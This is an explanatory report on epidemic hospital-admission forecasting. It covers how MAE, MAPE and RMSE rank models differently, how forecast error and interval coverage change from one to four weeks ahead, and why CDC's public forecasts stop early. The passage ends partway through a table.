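# How forecast error grows over four weeks in epidemic hospitalisation forecasting, and why MAE, MAPE and RMSE can rank models differently

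## What is being forecast, and how is the error measured?

Epidemic hospitalisation forecasting is the prediction, during an outbreak, of how many people with the disease hospitals will admit, usually one to four weeks ahead. It differs from scenario modelling, which explores months or years under stated assumptions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run forecasting challenges for influenza since 2013 and has supported one for COVID-19 since 2020, and both now centre on hospital admissions. Forecast errors grow with each week ahead. Forecasters most often summarise them with the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which can rank the same models differently. Interpreting either result requires knowing exactly which quantity the forecasters predicted and how they averaged their errors.

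### Admissions, cases and occupied beds

Hospital admissions are new patients admitted with the disease in a given day or week. In the United States, hospitals report these counts under rules set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large public insurance programmes. The current rules are in *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024). Since November 2024, most hospitals must report their figures for each Sunday-to-Saturday week by the following Tuesday night, and a hospital that persistently fails to do so can lose its place in the programmes.

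The number of occupied beds is a different quantity from admissions, and under the same rules a hospital may report admissions as a weekly total but occupancy as a snapshot of one day. Daily admissions can be added up to give a weekly total, but adding up daily occupancy would count a patient who stays all week seven times. Occupancy rises as long as admissions outnumber discharges and deaths, so it can peak after admissions have begun to fall.

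Health systems have used admissions forecasts to plan surge staffing, buy supplies and time elective procedures, according to *Behind the Model*, CDC's guide to its COVID-19 forecasts. Deaths are rarer than admissions, which makes them harder to forecast in small places. Reported cases are plentiful, but the number of cases per admission changes over time. In *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025) built a neural network to forecast admissions in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., and tested it on the Delta wave of 2021 and the Omicron wave that followed. They counted about 13 reported cases per admission in the Delta wave and about 29 in the Omicron wave, even though many people were by then testing at home and no longer appeared in the case counts. Converting Omicron cases into admissions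 at the Delta rate would have predicted about twice as many admissions as occurred.

### One round at a forecast hub

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format, scores them and combines them. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* runs on a weekly schedule. In one round from October 2026, hospitals had until Tuesday 13 October to report on the week ending Saturday 10 October. CDC's reporting system, the National Healthcare Safety Network, was due to release preliminary counts on Wednesday 14 October, and teams had until 11 pm Eastern Time that night to submit forecasts. The official counts follow on Fridays, after the deadline, so forecasters work from preliminary ones.

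Teams forecast admissions several weeks ahead for the country, the states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Each combination of place, week and horizon is one target. For each target, a team submits a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible outcome. Teams submit this distribution as 23 quantiles. The 0.975 quantile, for example, is the number that the team thinks admissions have a 97.5% chance of not exceeding. A point forecast is a single predicted number, commonly the median of the distribution.

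CDC then builds an ensemble by taking the median of the eligible submissions at each quantile. If three teams' central forecasts are 3,300, 3,600 and 4,400, the ensemble's is 3,600, and it would still be 3,600 if the highest were 10,000. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) lists 13 admissions forecasts from 12 groups in the October round. The ensemble forecast about 3,600 national admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% prediction interval from 2,500 to 5,800. The latest observed week had 3,800. For influenza, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists 37 forecasts from 29 groups.

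Hubs compare the models' forecasts with a persistence baseline, a reference forecast whose central prediction is that admissions stay at their latest observed level. In October that meant 3,800 for every week ahead. The baseline is crude, and a model that cannot beat it adds no useful information to the latest count. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) describes how FluSight, CDC's influenza hub, constructs the baseline's predictive distribution. FluSight takes every past week-to-week change in a given state, adds a copy of each with the sign reversed, smooths the result and centres it on the last count, cutting off anything below zero. Because every past rise has a matching fall, the central forecast stays at the last count.

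### Two traps in the word "horizon"

The forecast horizon is how far ahead the forecast week is, but hubs do not all start counting from the same week. In the 2022–23 influenza season, teams submitted their first forecasts on Monday 17 October 2022. Mathis and colleagues call the week then in progress, which ended on Saturday 22 October, "1-week ahead". CDC's hubs now number the week in progress 0. Under the guidelines in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the scored horizons, 0 to 3, should cover the four weeks after the latest official data. Teams may also submit a forecast for the previous week, horizon −1, but CDC does not score it because that week's count comes out on the day of the deadline.

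Applied to the October 2026 round, the two conventions give these labels:

| Week ending | Weeks after the last observed week | CDC hubs now | FluSight, 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October | 0 | −1 | none |
| 17 October | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 October | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 October | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 November | 4 | 3 | 4 |

So the forecast of 3,600 admissions has horizon 1 under CDC's current label, but it is for the second week past the data. Comparing a "1-week" error from 2022 with a "horizon 1" error from 2026 would therefore mean comparing an easier task with a harder one. For weekly targets in the first US hub for COVID-19, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which ran from 2020 to 2024, "1 week ahead" meant the current week if a team dated its forecast Sunday or Monday, and the next week if it dated the forecast Tuesday or later. Counting from the last observed week removes the ambiguity, because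 one week ahead is then the first week without data, whatever number a hub gives it.

Daily and weekly targets are also easy to confuse. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of daily admissions, 1 to 28 days ahead, until it stopped taking submissions in May 2024. The error for admissions on day 28 behaves differently from the error for total admissions in week 4, because the weekly error is the sum of seven daily errors, and positive and negative errors can cancel. For example, if the daily forecasts miss by +10, −8, +6, −12, +5, −4 and +7, the absolute errors add up to 52, an average of 7.4 admissions a day, but the weekly total is off by only 4.

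That cancellation applies to noise, such as weekend dips in reporting and the batches that arrive late on a Monday. If the daily errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of the weekly total is only $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ times the daily one, while the total itself is about seven times a day's admissions, so the relative error shrinks by a factor of 2.6. But a team that expects growth to continue past the peak will overshoot on all seven days, so nothing cancels and the weekly miss is the sum of the daily misses. The weekly miss is therefore at most seven times the average daily miss, and how far it falls below that depends on the kind of error.

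Wang and colleagues use an approach between these two. They forecast single days, from day 1 to day 28, but scored every forecast against a 7-day rolling average of admissions, because daily reports vary with weekends and holidays. If the average covers the preceding seven days, the "observed" value for day 28 is one-seventh of the total for days 22 to 28. This choice is sensible, but it probably helps their own model somewhat. They trained the network on the smoothed series, whereas the hub's teams predicted daily admissions, so any weekday pattern in those teams' forecasts counts as error. The effect should be largest for forecasts a few days ahead, where other errors are still small.

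### Three averages of the same misses

Hubs mostly score whole predictive distributions, with a measure called the weighted interval score, but MAE, MAPE and RMSE need only a point forecast. Write $y_i$ for the observed admissions in target $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the point forecast and $N$ for the number of targets. Then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|y_i - \hat{y}_i|}{y_i}$$

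$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(\hat y_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (\hat y_N - y_N)^2}{N}}$$

MAE and RMSE are in admissions, MAPE in per cent. All three ignore whether the forecast was too high or too low. Here they are on three invented targets, a large, a middling and a small state in the same week:

| State | Observed | Forecast | Miss | Miss as % of observed | Squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 10,000 |
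| Middling | 200 | 230 | 30 | 15% | 900 |
| Small | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 100 |
| Average | | | 46.7 | 25% | 3,666.7 |

The MAE is 46.7 admissions and the MAPE is 25%. The mean squared error is 3,666.7, and its square root, the RMSE, is 60.6 admissions. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every error is the same size.

MAPE is undefined when the observed count is zero, because the formula divides by that count, and it can become very large when the count is close to zero. If the small state had observed 1 admission against a forecast of 11, the miss would still be 10, but the MAPE over the three states would jump from 25% to 342%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and judge it very unlikely for state-level counts. That is reasonable for the two surges they studied, but less safe in general. In February 2021 the organisers of the first COVID-19 hub had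 to adjust one of their checks on incoming forecasts because some locations had reported no admissions for two weeks. An evaluator who meets a zero has to drop the target or change the formula, and should report which.

The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the three states above belong to a quiet week, and that in the next week, during a surge, the same model misses by 400, 60 and 20 admissions. The RMSE for that week is 233.8. One way to summarise the fortnight is to average the two weekly RMSEs, which gives 147.2. Another is to pool all six targets, average the six squared misses and take a single square root at the end, which gives 170.8. Neither is a mistake. They are linked by an identity:

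$$(\text{pooled RMSE})^2 = (\text{mean of weekly RMSEs})^2 + \text{variance of weekly RMSEs}$$

This holds when every week has the same number of targets and the variance is the plain average of squared deviations. The pooled RMSE is therefore larger than the average of the weekly RMSEs unless the model was equally accurate every week, and the gap is widest for models with small errors in calm weeks and large ones in surges. This gap can reverse a ranking. A second model with an RMSE of 160 in both weeks scores 160 by either method, so it ranks below the first model on the average of weekly RMSEs and above it on the pooled RMSE. Wang and colleagues calculated the RMSE across their 51 places for each forecast date and then averaged over the dates, so their figures would not match a pooled RMSE on the same forecasts.

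Neither MAE nor MAPE has this problem as long as each week contributes the same number of targets. In the example, both calculations give an MAE of 103.3. MAPE has a related problem, however, because it is an average of ratios. Dividing the quiet week's total misses (140) by its total admissions (1,220) gives 11.5%, less than half the MAPE of 25%. A paper may call either number a percentage error.

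### Which version of the truth?

The observed counts also change, because hospitals report late and correct earlier figures, so an evaluation must specify which version of the data it scores forecasts against. For example, CDC described its count of 3,800 admissions for the week ending 10 October 2026 as "so far reported". Fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data nationally and in 33 of the jurisdictions.

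The effect of data revisions on measured error varies. For influenza, Mathis and colleagues found that 94% of updates to state-level counts in 2021–22 changed them by fewer than 10 admissions, compared with 83% in 2022–23, and that updates often came within two weeks of first publication. Changes that small should have little effect on MAE in a large state, but in a state with 20 admissions a week, a correction of 9 changes the percentage error considerably. Mathis and colleagues scored forecasts for the first season against the data available on 12 September 2022 and those for the second against the data available on 13 June 2023.

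A single study may need two versions of the data. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested whether an influenza ensemble improves when teams with better recent scores get more weight. They computed the weights from the data available when each forecast came in, because later corrections did not yet exist, and judged the ensembles against data as of 19 July 2025. They left out targets after 1 May 2024, when mandatory hospital reporting paused for six months.

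Revisions also affect the forecasts. If later reports raised the 3,800 to 4,200, that round's persistence baseline would have started 400 admissions too low, and it would carry that shortfall through all four weeks even if admissions never changed.

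## How much does error grow from one week to four weeks ahead?

In the Delta and Omicron waves of COVID-19 in the United States, the average miss 28 days ahead was between 2.9 and 4.7 times the average miss 7 days ahead, depending on the wave and the model. These ratios come from the daily results of Wang and colleagues, who published MAE, MAPE and RMSE for four models at each horizon from 1 to 28 days. For influenza, Mathis and colleagues instead published how often the observed count fell within the forecasters' stated intervals for each horizon. That share falls as the horizon lengthens, and in the worst weeks it falls by a large amount.

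### Four models in two waves

Wang and colleagues scored forecasts made on 15 Mondays in the Delta wave (21 June to 27 September 2021) and 10 in the Omicron wave (6 December 2021 to 7 February 2022). Both periods include a rise, a peak and a decline. Each date has forecasts for 51 places, so the average error for any given number of days ahead covers 765 forecasts in Delta and 510 in Omicron. These provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because states tend to surge together and forecasts made a week apart cover three of the same four weeks.

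Their own model is a neural network that uses each state's recent cases and admissions, plus the admission rates of other states, which are weighted more heavily when more Facebook friendships link the two states. The other three models come from the first COVID-19 hub. One is the persistence baseline. Another, the "four-week ensemble", is the unweighted median of all eligible submissions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub describes the third, the "trained ensemble", as a weighted median of the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks.

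Here is the MAE, in daily admissions per state. The ratios use the unrounded figures.

| Wave | Model | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 28 | Day 28 ÷ day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Neural network | 19 | 37 | 64 | 86 | 4.7 |
| Delta | Four-week ensemble | 30 | 50 | 70 | 89 | 2.9 |
| Delta | Trained ensemble | 38 | 67 | 104 | 147 | 3.8 |
| Delta | Persistence baseline | 32 | 55 | 78 | 100 | 3.1 |
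| Omicron | Neural network | 29 | 65 | 97 | 118 | 4.1 |
| Omicron | Four-week ensemble | 57 | 107 | 152 | 187 | 3.3 |
| Omicron | Trained ensemble | 68 | 136 | 194 | 225 | 3.3 |
| Omicron | Persistence baseline | 76 | 132 | 182 | 222 | 2.9 |

The four-week ensemble's MAE grew almost linearly in Delta, rising by 20, 20 and 19 admissions in the second, third and fourth weeks. In Omicron its growth slowed, with rises of 50, 45 and 36 over the same weeks.

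The network has the highest ratio in both waves, mainly because it starts from the lowest error. In Omicron its MAE rose by 89 admissions between day 7 and day 28, the smallest rise of the four, while the baseline's rose by 146. In Delta the network's MAE rose by 68, almost the same as the baseline's 67. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model is poor, and a forecast that was equally bad at every horizon would have a ratio of 1.

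The percentage errors grew differently in the two waves:

| Wave | Model | MAPE, day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 28 | Day 28 ÷ day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Neural network | 16% | 27% | 43% | 54% | 3.3 |
| Delta | Four-week ensemble | 24% | 34% | 45% | 54% | 2.2 |
| Delta | Trained ensemble | 28% | 41% | 57% | 77% | 2.8 |
| Delta | Persistence baseline | 33% | 40% | 50% | 59% | 1.8 |
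| Omicron | Neural network | 12% | 25% | 39% | 51% | 4.2 |
| Omicron | Four-week ensemble | 21% | 37% | 58% | 84% | 4.0 |
| Omicron | Trained ensemble | 23% | 43% | 67% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Omicron | Persistence baseline | 28% | 53% | 86% | 131% | 4.7 |

Error growth depends on the measure and the wave, so a growth factor means little without both. For the four-week ensemble, MAE grew by a similar factor in both waves, but MAPE grew 2.2-fold in Delta and 4.0-fold in Omicron. In Omicron, its MAPE rose by 16, 21 and then 26 percentage points in successive weeks, while the growth in its MAE slowed. The baseline's error grew the slowest of the four in Delta and the fastest in Omicron.

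RMSE tells almost the same story as MAE:

| Wave | Model | RMSE, day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 28 | Day 28 ÷ day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Neural network | 38 | 76 | 129 | 170 | 4.5 |
| Delta | Four-week ensemble | 64 | 105 | 145 | 183 | 2.9 |
| Delta | Trained ensemble | 80 | 141 | 220 | 302 | 3.8 |
| Delta | Persistence baseline | 67 | 116 | 164 | 207 | 3.1 |
| Omicron | Neural network | 50 | 110 | 163 | 204 | 4.1 |
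| Omicron | Four-week ensemble | 97 | 191 | 274 | 342 | 3.5 |
| Omicron | Trained ensemble | 118 | 240 | 360 | 413 | 3.5 |
| Omicron | Persistence baseline | 130 | 226 | 313 | 378 | 2.9 |

For every model, RMSE and MAE grow by similar factors from day 7 to day 28, within about 0.2 of each other. The gap between them widens as both grow, but the ratio of RMSE to MAE changes little. For the four-week ensemble during Omicron, the gap grew from about 40 admissions on day 7 to about 154 on day 28, while RMSE rose from 1.7 to 1.8 times MAE.

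### The jump on day 15

In Delta, the network's MAE jumps by 10.6 admissions between day 14 and day 15, from 37.2 to 47.8, compared with a rise of 2.5 on a typical day. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the jump, but the way they built the model explains it.

For each day ahead, the published forecast is the median of 15 predictions from separately trained networks. Four come from networks that predict one week, seven from networks that predict two weeks, and four from networks that predict all 28 days. On day 15, the forecast switches to new sets of one-week and two-week networks. This replaces 11 of the 15 predictions, enough to move the median a long way. On days 8 and 22, only the four one-week networks change, and the MAE rises by 3.9 and 6.2 respectively.

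The new networks predicted too low during Delta. The weighted interval score (WIS), which extends absolute error to a whole predictive distribution, is made up of a term for the width of the intervals and penalties for predicting too low or too high. Between days 14 and 15, the network's penalty for predicting too low rose from 8.8 to 15.8, while its penalty for predicting too high rose only from 7.9 to 9.2 and the width term hardly changed.

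Wang and colleagues attribute the network's weaker third and fourth weeks in Delta to a shortage of training data for long-range prediction during surges. The dates fit that explanation. They planned to train on the latest 15 months of data, but their data began on 27 July 2020, so the first Delta forecasts had less than 11 months to train on. By Omicron the full 15 months were available, and the same changeover had no visible effect on the MAE, which rose by 5.8 on day 15 and by 5.5 and 5.2 on the days either side.

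The jump slightly inflates the network's error growth in Delta. If the excess of about 8 admissions persisted to day 28, removing it would lower the ratio from 4.7 to 4.2, which would still be the highest of the four.

### How far to trust the ratios

Scoring daily forecasts against a 7-day average adds error even on day 1. In Delta, the baseline's MAPE was 29% one day ahead and rose only to 33% by day 7. Admissions do not change by 29% overnight, so most of the day-1 error must come from the difference between the single day's raw count that the baseline repeats and the 7-day average.

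The network, trained on the smoothed series, had a MAPE of only 5.7% on day 1. If the average was trailing, six of the seven days averaged in the "observed" value for day 1 were already known when the forecast was made. This overlap would shrink daily and be gone by day 7, so it would not affect the figures in the tables, but it would make the network look more accurate than it is over the first few days.

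Error also rose more on Mondays. In Delta, the four-week ensemble's MAE rose from the day before by an average of 6.0 admissions on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 after a Monday forecast, which are all Mondays, against 2.2 on other days. The difference was smaller in Omicron, at 8.2 against 5.8. The most likely cause is that teams predicted a weekly pattern that smoothing had removed from the target.

Which model ranks first can depend on the forecast day. In the Delta forecasts, the network's error is 3 admissions lower than the ensemble's on day 28 but 1 admission higher on day 27. Averaged over the fourth week, both models have an MAE of 78.6.

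The smoothing also affects the growth ratios. Weekday noise is about as large one week ahead as four weeks ahead, so it makes up a bigger share of the day-7 error than of the day-28 error, which lowers the ratio. The hub's models would probably show steeper growth than the 2.9 to 3.8 in the MAE table if they were scored on weekly totals, where much of that noise cancels. So part of the difference between the network's fast error growth and the hub models' slower growth comes from the scoring.

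The ratio also depends on which days are compared. For the four-week ensemble, dividing the average error over days 22 to 28 by the average over days 1 to 7 gives 3.5 in Delta and 4.5 in Omicron, instead of 2.9 and 3.3. These ratios are higher because the middle of the first week is day 4.

The network's forecasts are also retrospective. Wang and colleagues rightly trained it for each date only on data up to that date, but they could still see how design choices performed in the waves they were testing. For example, they tried adding Google search trends and dropped them partly because the gain appeared in only some of the evaluation weeks. The hub's teams could not revise their forecasts after seeing the results. This matters more for the size of the network's lead than for how quickly its error grows.

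Wang and colleagues also dropped a variant that used case rates in connected states. In the Omicron forecasts, its reported MAE matched the final network's on day 1, at 13.2, but reached 243 on day 28, worse than the persistence baseline. These figures suggest a sharp loss of accuracy over four weeks, but they need checking. On all 28 days, the variant's RMSE is 1.709 times its MAE and its MAPE is 0.407 times its MAE, to within rounding. These ratios would vary from day to day if each metric had been computed separately from real errors. The four models in the main comparison show no such pattern. The team has released its code, so someone could recompute the variant's scores.

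### Influenza: how often the intervals held

A point forecast's error can grow without misleading anyone, provided that the forecaster's stated uncertainty grows with it. Coverage, the share of observations that fall inside a prediction interval, tests whether it does. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage at both one and four weeks ahead.

During Omicron, the hub's uncertainty grew less than its error as forecasts reached further ahead. Between day 7 and day 28, the width part of the four-week ensemble's WIS grew 1.8-fold, while its penalties for predicting too low or too high grew 4.4-fold. Wang and colleagues report that, over the whole evaluation, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 69% of observed values and the network's 90%.

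The network's 21-point advantage in coverage is hard to reconcile with its other scores. During Omicron, its intervals were 56% as wide as the ensemble's, judging by the width component of the score, and its average error was 61% as large. The two models' intervals were therefore about equally wide relative to their errors. Such a gap in coverage is possible only if the network's errors were unusually concentrated in a few places or dates.

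Mathis and colleagues report coverage week by week for influenza. Their evaluation differs from that of Wang and colleagues in most respects. It used only real-time forecasts of weekly totals, from the later part of one influenza season and most of the next. For 2021–22 they scored forecasts made from 21 February to 20 June 2022, which gave mandatory reporting of influenza admissions, begun on 2 February, time to stabilise. For 2022–23 they scored those made from 17 October 2022 to 15 May 2023. They included only models from teams that had submitted at least 75% of the targets for the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, which left 21 models in the first season and 16 in the second, besides the hub's own ensemble and baseline.

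They tabulate MAE and WIS only for all four horizons together, so coverage is their main numerical evidence on the effect of horizon. These are the figures for 95% intervals, counting weeks from the last observed one:

| Season | Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | FluSight ensemble | 89.3% | 86.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| 2021–22 | CMU-TimeSeries | 90.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 86.5% |
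| 2021–22 | Persistence baseline | 82.3% | 84.2% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| 2022–23 | FluSight ensemble | 85.8% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| 2022–23 | CMU-TimeSeries | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.7% |
| 2022–23 | Persistence baseline | 78.7% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |

The ensemble's average coverage fell modestly between one and four weeks ahead, by 6 percentage points in 2021–22 and 8 in 2022–23. In its worst week of 2021–22, coverage was 75% at one week ahead and 62% at four. In 2022–23, the lows were 29% and 15%. At 15% coverage, the observed count fell inside the interval in about 8 of the 52 places.

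The timing of the lows is linked to the rise and peak in admissions. The one-week low of 2022–23 came in late November, when admissions were climbing steeply towards a national peak of 26,600 a week. The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts by WIS that season were for the week ending 3 December, close to that peak. Only one model, which was built on human judgment, kept its 95% coverage above 80% from October to January, but it did not submit enough forecasts to qualify for the full comparison.

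Mathis and colleagues also report the share of weeks in which the ensemble's coverage reached 90%. In 2022–23 this share barely changed with horizon, at 65%, 68%, 65% and 61% for one, two, three and four weeks ahead, yet average coverage fell by 8 points. The decline therefore came from the weeks below 90%, in which coverage became much worse at longer horizons. A user who saw only the season's average would underestimate both how dependable the forecast was in calm periods and how badly it could fail in a surge. In 2021–22, by contrast, the share of weeks reaching 90% fell from 56% at one week ahead to 39% at four.

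Coverage does not always fall as the horizon lengthens. Of the 18 models in the 2022–23 comparison, 14 had higher coverage at one week than at four, but CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model from Carnegie Mellon University, stayed between 86% and 87% throughout. It also had a better WIS than the FluSight ensemble in both seasons, so its coverage did not come from uselessly wide intervals. An ensemble from the University of Massachusetts did rely on wide intervals. In 2021–22 its coverage was at least 96% at every horizon, but its WIS was slightly worse than the FluSight ensemble's.

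### Later seasons

Evaluations of more recent influenza seasons have tended to pool the forecast horizons. Frutos and colleagues reported that the FluSight ensemble's 95% prediction intervals for states and territories had coverage of 81% in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25. Taken alone, these figures look like a lasting improvement.

In *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) scored the FluSight ensemble for comparison with their own model. The ensemble's 90% intervals covered 86% of observed values in 2023–24 but only 76% in 2024–25. The 2024–25 result differs from that of Frutos and colleagues by 15 points, and the slightly narrower interval cannot explain that gap by itself. The choice of weeks probably explains much of it. Frutos and colleagues needed six weeks of submissions before they could build their weighted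 ensembles, so their scores for that season begin around January 2025 and miss the early weeks. Pooled coverage depends heavily on whether it includes the weeks of fastest change.

CDC plots the national WIS of the current COVID-19 hub's models for forecasts made 9 and 23 days ahead in its guide *Behind the Model*. The graphs show that scores worsen at the longer horizon, which CDC says is true of all forecast models, but CDC gives no numbers from which to calculate a growth factor. The graphs also have different vertical scales, and CDC cut the 23-day graph off at 20,000 to keep it legible. CDC describes the graphs as "one-week ahead" and "four-week ahead", although the two horizons are only two weeks apart.

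The daily tables in Wang and colleagues, which cover two waves in 2021 and 2022, are still the most detailed measurement in this report of how the error itself grows. Models have changed since then, and the later pooled scores don't show whether error now grows more slowly.

### Why the public forecasts stop early

The first COVID-19 hub initially published ensemble forecasts of admissions for 28 days ahead. On 27 September 2021, the last Delta forecast date in the study by Wang and colleagues, it shortened its official ensemble forecasts of admissions to 14 days. It also cut its case forecasts to one week that day, after reducing them from four weeks to two earlier that month.

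Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), a group that included the hub's leaders, explained why. One week ahead, the ensemble's 95% intervals had tolerable coverage for cases, admissions and deaths, containing between 89% and 92% of observations. Coverage declined with horizon, fastest for cases, where it was below 80% at three and four weeks, and slowest for deaths, where it was still 88% at four. Runs of consecutive weeks with much lower coverage decided the matter, rather than these averages. In more than one wave, the intervals for cases and admissions had contained fewer than half of the observations during such runs.

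They had set no criterion in advance, but after looking at the results they settled on an informal rule that a forecast fit for the public should never have more than three consecutive weeks with 95% coverage below 50%. Almost all the targets they suspended had failed this rule. Because very wide intervals can pass any coverage test, they also compared the ensemble's WIS with the baseline's. The ensemble's advantage grew with horizon for deaths, from 33% to 47%, but shrank for admissions. During the Delta wave, its admissions forecasts did worse than the baseline's in several weeks, especially at the longer horizons.

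Choosing a rule after seeing the results is not ideal, because one can always find a cutoff that separates out the targets one already distrusts. But this rule addresses the harm that matters most here, which is an interval that stays too narrow for a month during a surge. A hospital can allow for a wide interval much more easily.

Reich and colleagues said they would reconsider the 14-day limit if later evidence covered both the upswing and the downswing of another wave. Omicron provided such a wave within months. The hub had kept producing the four-week ensemble for research, and Wang and colleagues scored it. They found that its WIS during Omicron was lower than the baseline's by 26% on day 7, 22% on day 14, 19% on day 21 and 16% on day 28. On average, the withheld forecasts were therefore better than assuming no change, even four weeks ahead. Their intervals were still far too narrow,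 as the 69% coverage shows. The hub's standard was the reliability of the stated uncertainty, so Omicron gave little reason to restore the longer horizon, and the official ensemble stayed at 14 days until the hub closed.

CDC set its own criteria for which forecasts to publish. Reich and colleagues noted in 2021 that these criteria changed over time, so CDC might show case forecasts for one week ahead at some times and four weeks ahead at others. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub later built a separate ensemble for CDC, with a forecast horizon that followed CDC's rules on recent performance and could extend past 14 days.

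CDC's current public page uses fixed wording for its forecast range, "this week and the next 2 weeks". In the October 2026 round, that meant forecasts up to the week ending 31 October, three weeks past the last observed week. The hub also combines its teams' forecasts for the week ending 7 November, but CDC leaves that week off the public graph and gives no reason there. CDC does warn that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes, and the record from 2021 makes declining reliability the obvious explanation, but that is an inference. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* covers the same span, which suggests a general policy more than a response to the COVID-19 models' recent performance.

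In practice, the public range is close to the old 14-day limit. When CDC updated the COVID-19 page on Friday 16 October, the first of the three forecast weeks had one day left, so readers could see 15 days ahead. The fourth week is still available among the submissions in the hub's public repository.

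## Why does error grow, and why do absolute and percentage errors grow differently?

In an epidemic, admissions tend to change each week by some proportion of their current level. A four-week forecast therefore multiplies four weekly growth factors, and any errors in them compound. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the growth of the error easy to work out.

### From a growth-rate error to an admissions error

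The growth rate is the weekly change in the natural logarithm of admissions, so a growth rate of 0.26 means a rise of about 30% a week. Write $y_0$ for admissions in the last observed week and $\bar r$ for the average growth rate over the next $h$ weeks. Admissions in week $h$ are then

$$y_h = y_0\, e^{\bar r h}$$

A forecaster who starts from the right level but expects an average growth rate of $\hat r$ predicts $\hat y_h = y_0\, e^{\hat r h}$. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

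$$\log \hat y_h - \log y_h = (\hat r - \bar r)\,h = d\,h$$

where $d$ is the error in the growth rate. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, derive the same result. The starting level drops out, so the log error is the same for a large state as for a small one. Late reports, which leave the starting level wrong, add the same log error at every horizon.

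Suppose $d$ is 0.1, which is what a forecaster gets by expecting growth of 20% a week when the true figure is just under 9%. The table shows how far off the forecast is, along with the result for a forecaster who is too low by the same amount:

| Weeks ahead | Log error (size) | Growth rate 0.1 too high | Growth rate 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11% too high | 10% too low |
| 2 | 0.2 | 22% too high | 18% too low |
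| 3 | 0.3 | 35% too high | 26% too low |
| 4 | 0.4 | 49% too high | 33% too low |

The two forecasters are equally wrong about the growth rate, but the one who guessed high has the larger error in admissions. By Bosse and colleagues' algebra, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger is $e^{-|d|h}$, which here is 0.90 after one week and 0.67 after four.

### Three patterns of growth

The log error is always $d$ times $h$, but $d$ can vary with the horizon. How fast the error grows depends on what the forecaster failed to foresee.

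Suppose first that the forecaster has the underlying growth rate right, but each week an unpredictable shock moves admissions up or down by some proportion, and the next week starts from the new level. Because the shocks are independent, they partly cancel, and their variances add on the log scale. The variance of the log error is therefore four times as large after four weeks as after one, and the typical log error is twice as large.

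If the forecaster gets the growth rate wrong by the same amount and in the same direction every week, the weekly errors don't cancel, so the log error is four times as large after four weeks as after one.

Growth can be faster still if the growth rate itself drifts. Say the forecaster knows the current growth rate exactly, but it then changes by a random amount every week. A change in the first week affects the growth of all four weeks, so it counts four times in the final level. A change in the second week counts three times, and so on. The typical log error at week 4, relative to week 1, is

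$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2+3^2+4^2} = \sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$$

| Source of error | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks to the level | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Constant growth-rate error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Drifting growth rate | 1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Real forecasts contain a mixture of these, plus constant noise in the observed counts, which lowers the ratio. A single ratio is therefore hard to interpret. If the growth rate drifts and the noise is as large as the first week's drift error, the week-4 ratio is $\sqrt{31/2} \approx 3.9$, which is close to the 4 that a constant growth-rate error gives. The ratios for weeks 2 and 3 help somewhat to distinguish the two cases, because they are 1.7 and 2.7 for the mixture and 2 and 3 for the constant error.

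### A check on European forecasts

Bosse and colleagues provide data for testing whether error really grows in something like a straight line. They studied forecasts that the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected for 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. The forecasts were of reported cases and deaths, not admissions. For each horizon they fitted the hub ensemble's WIS as a function of its median forecast $m$:

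$$\text{WIS} = e^{\alpha} m^{\beta}$$

They wanted to know how scores scale with the size of an outbreak, but their coefficients also show how scores grow with horizon for an outbreak of a given size. The median observed counts in their data were 10,163 cases and 53 deaths a week. Putting those into the fitted equations gives:

| Weeks ahead | WIS, cases | Relative to week 1 | WIS, deaths | Relative to week 1 |
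|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,367 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2,562 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3,869 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
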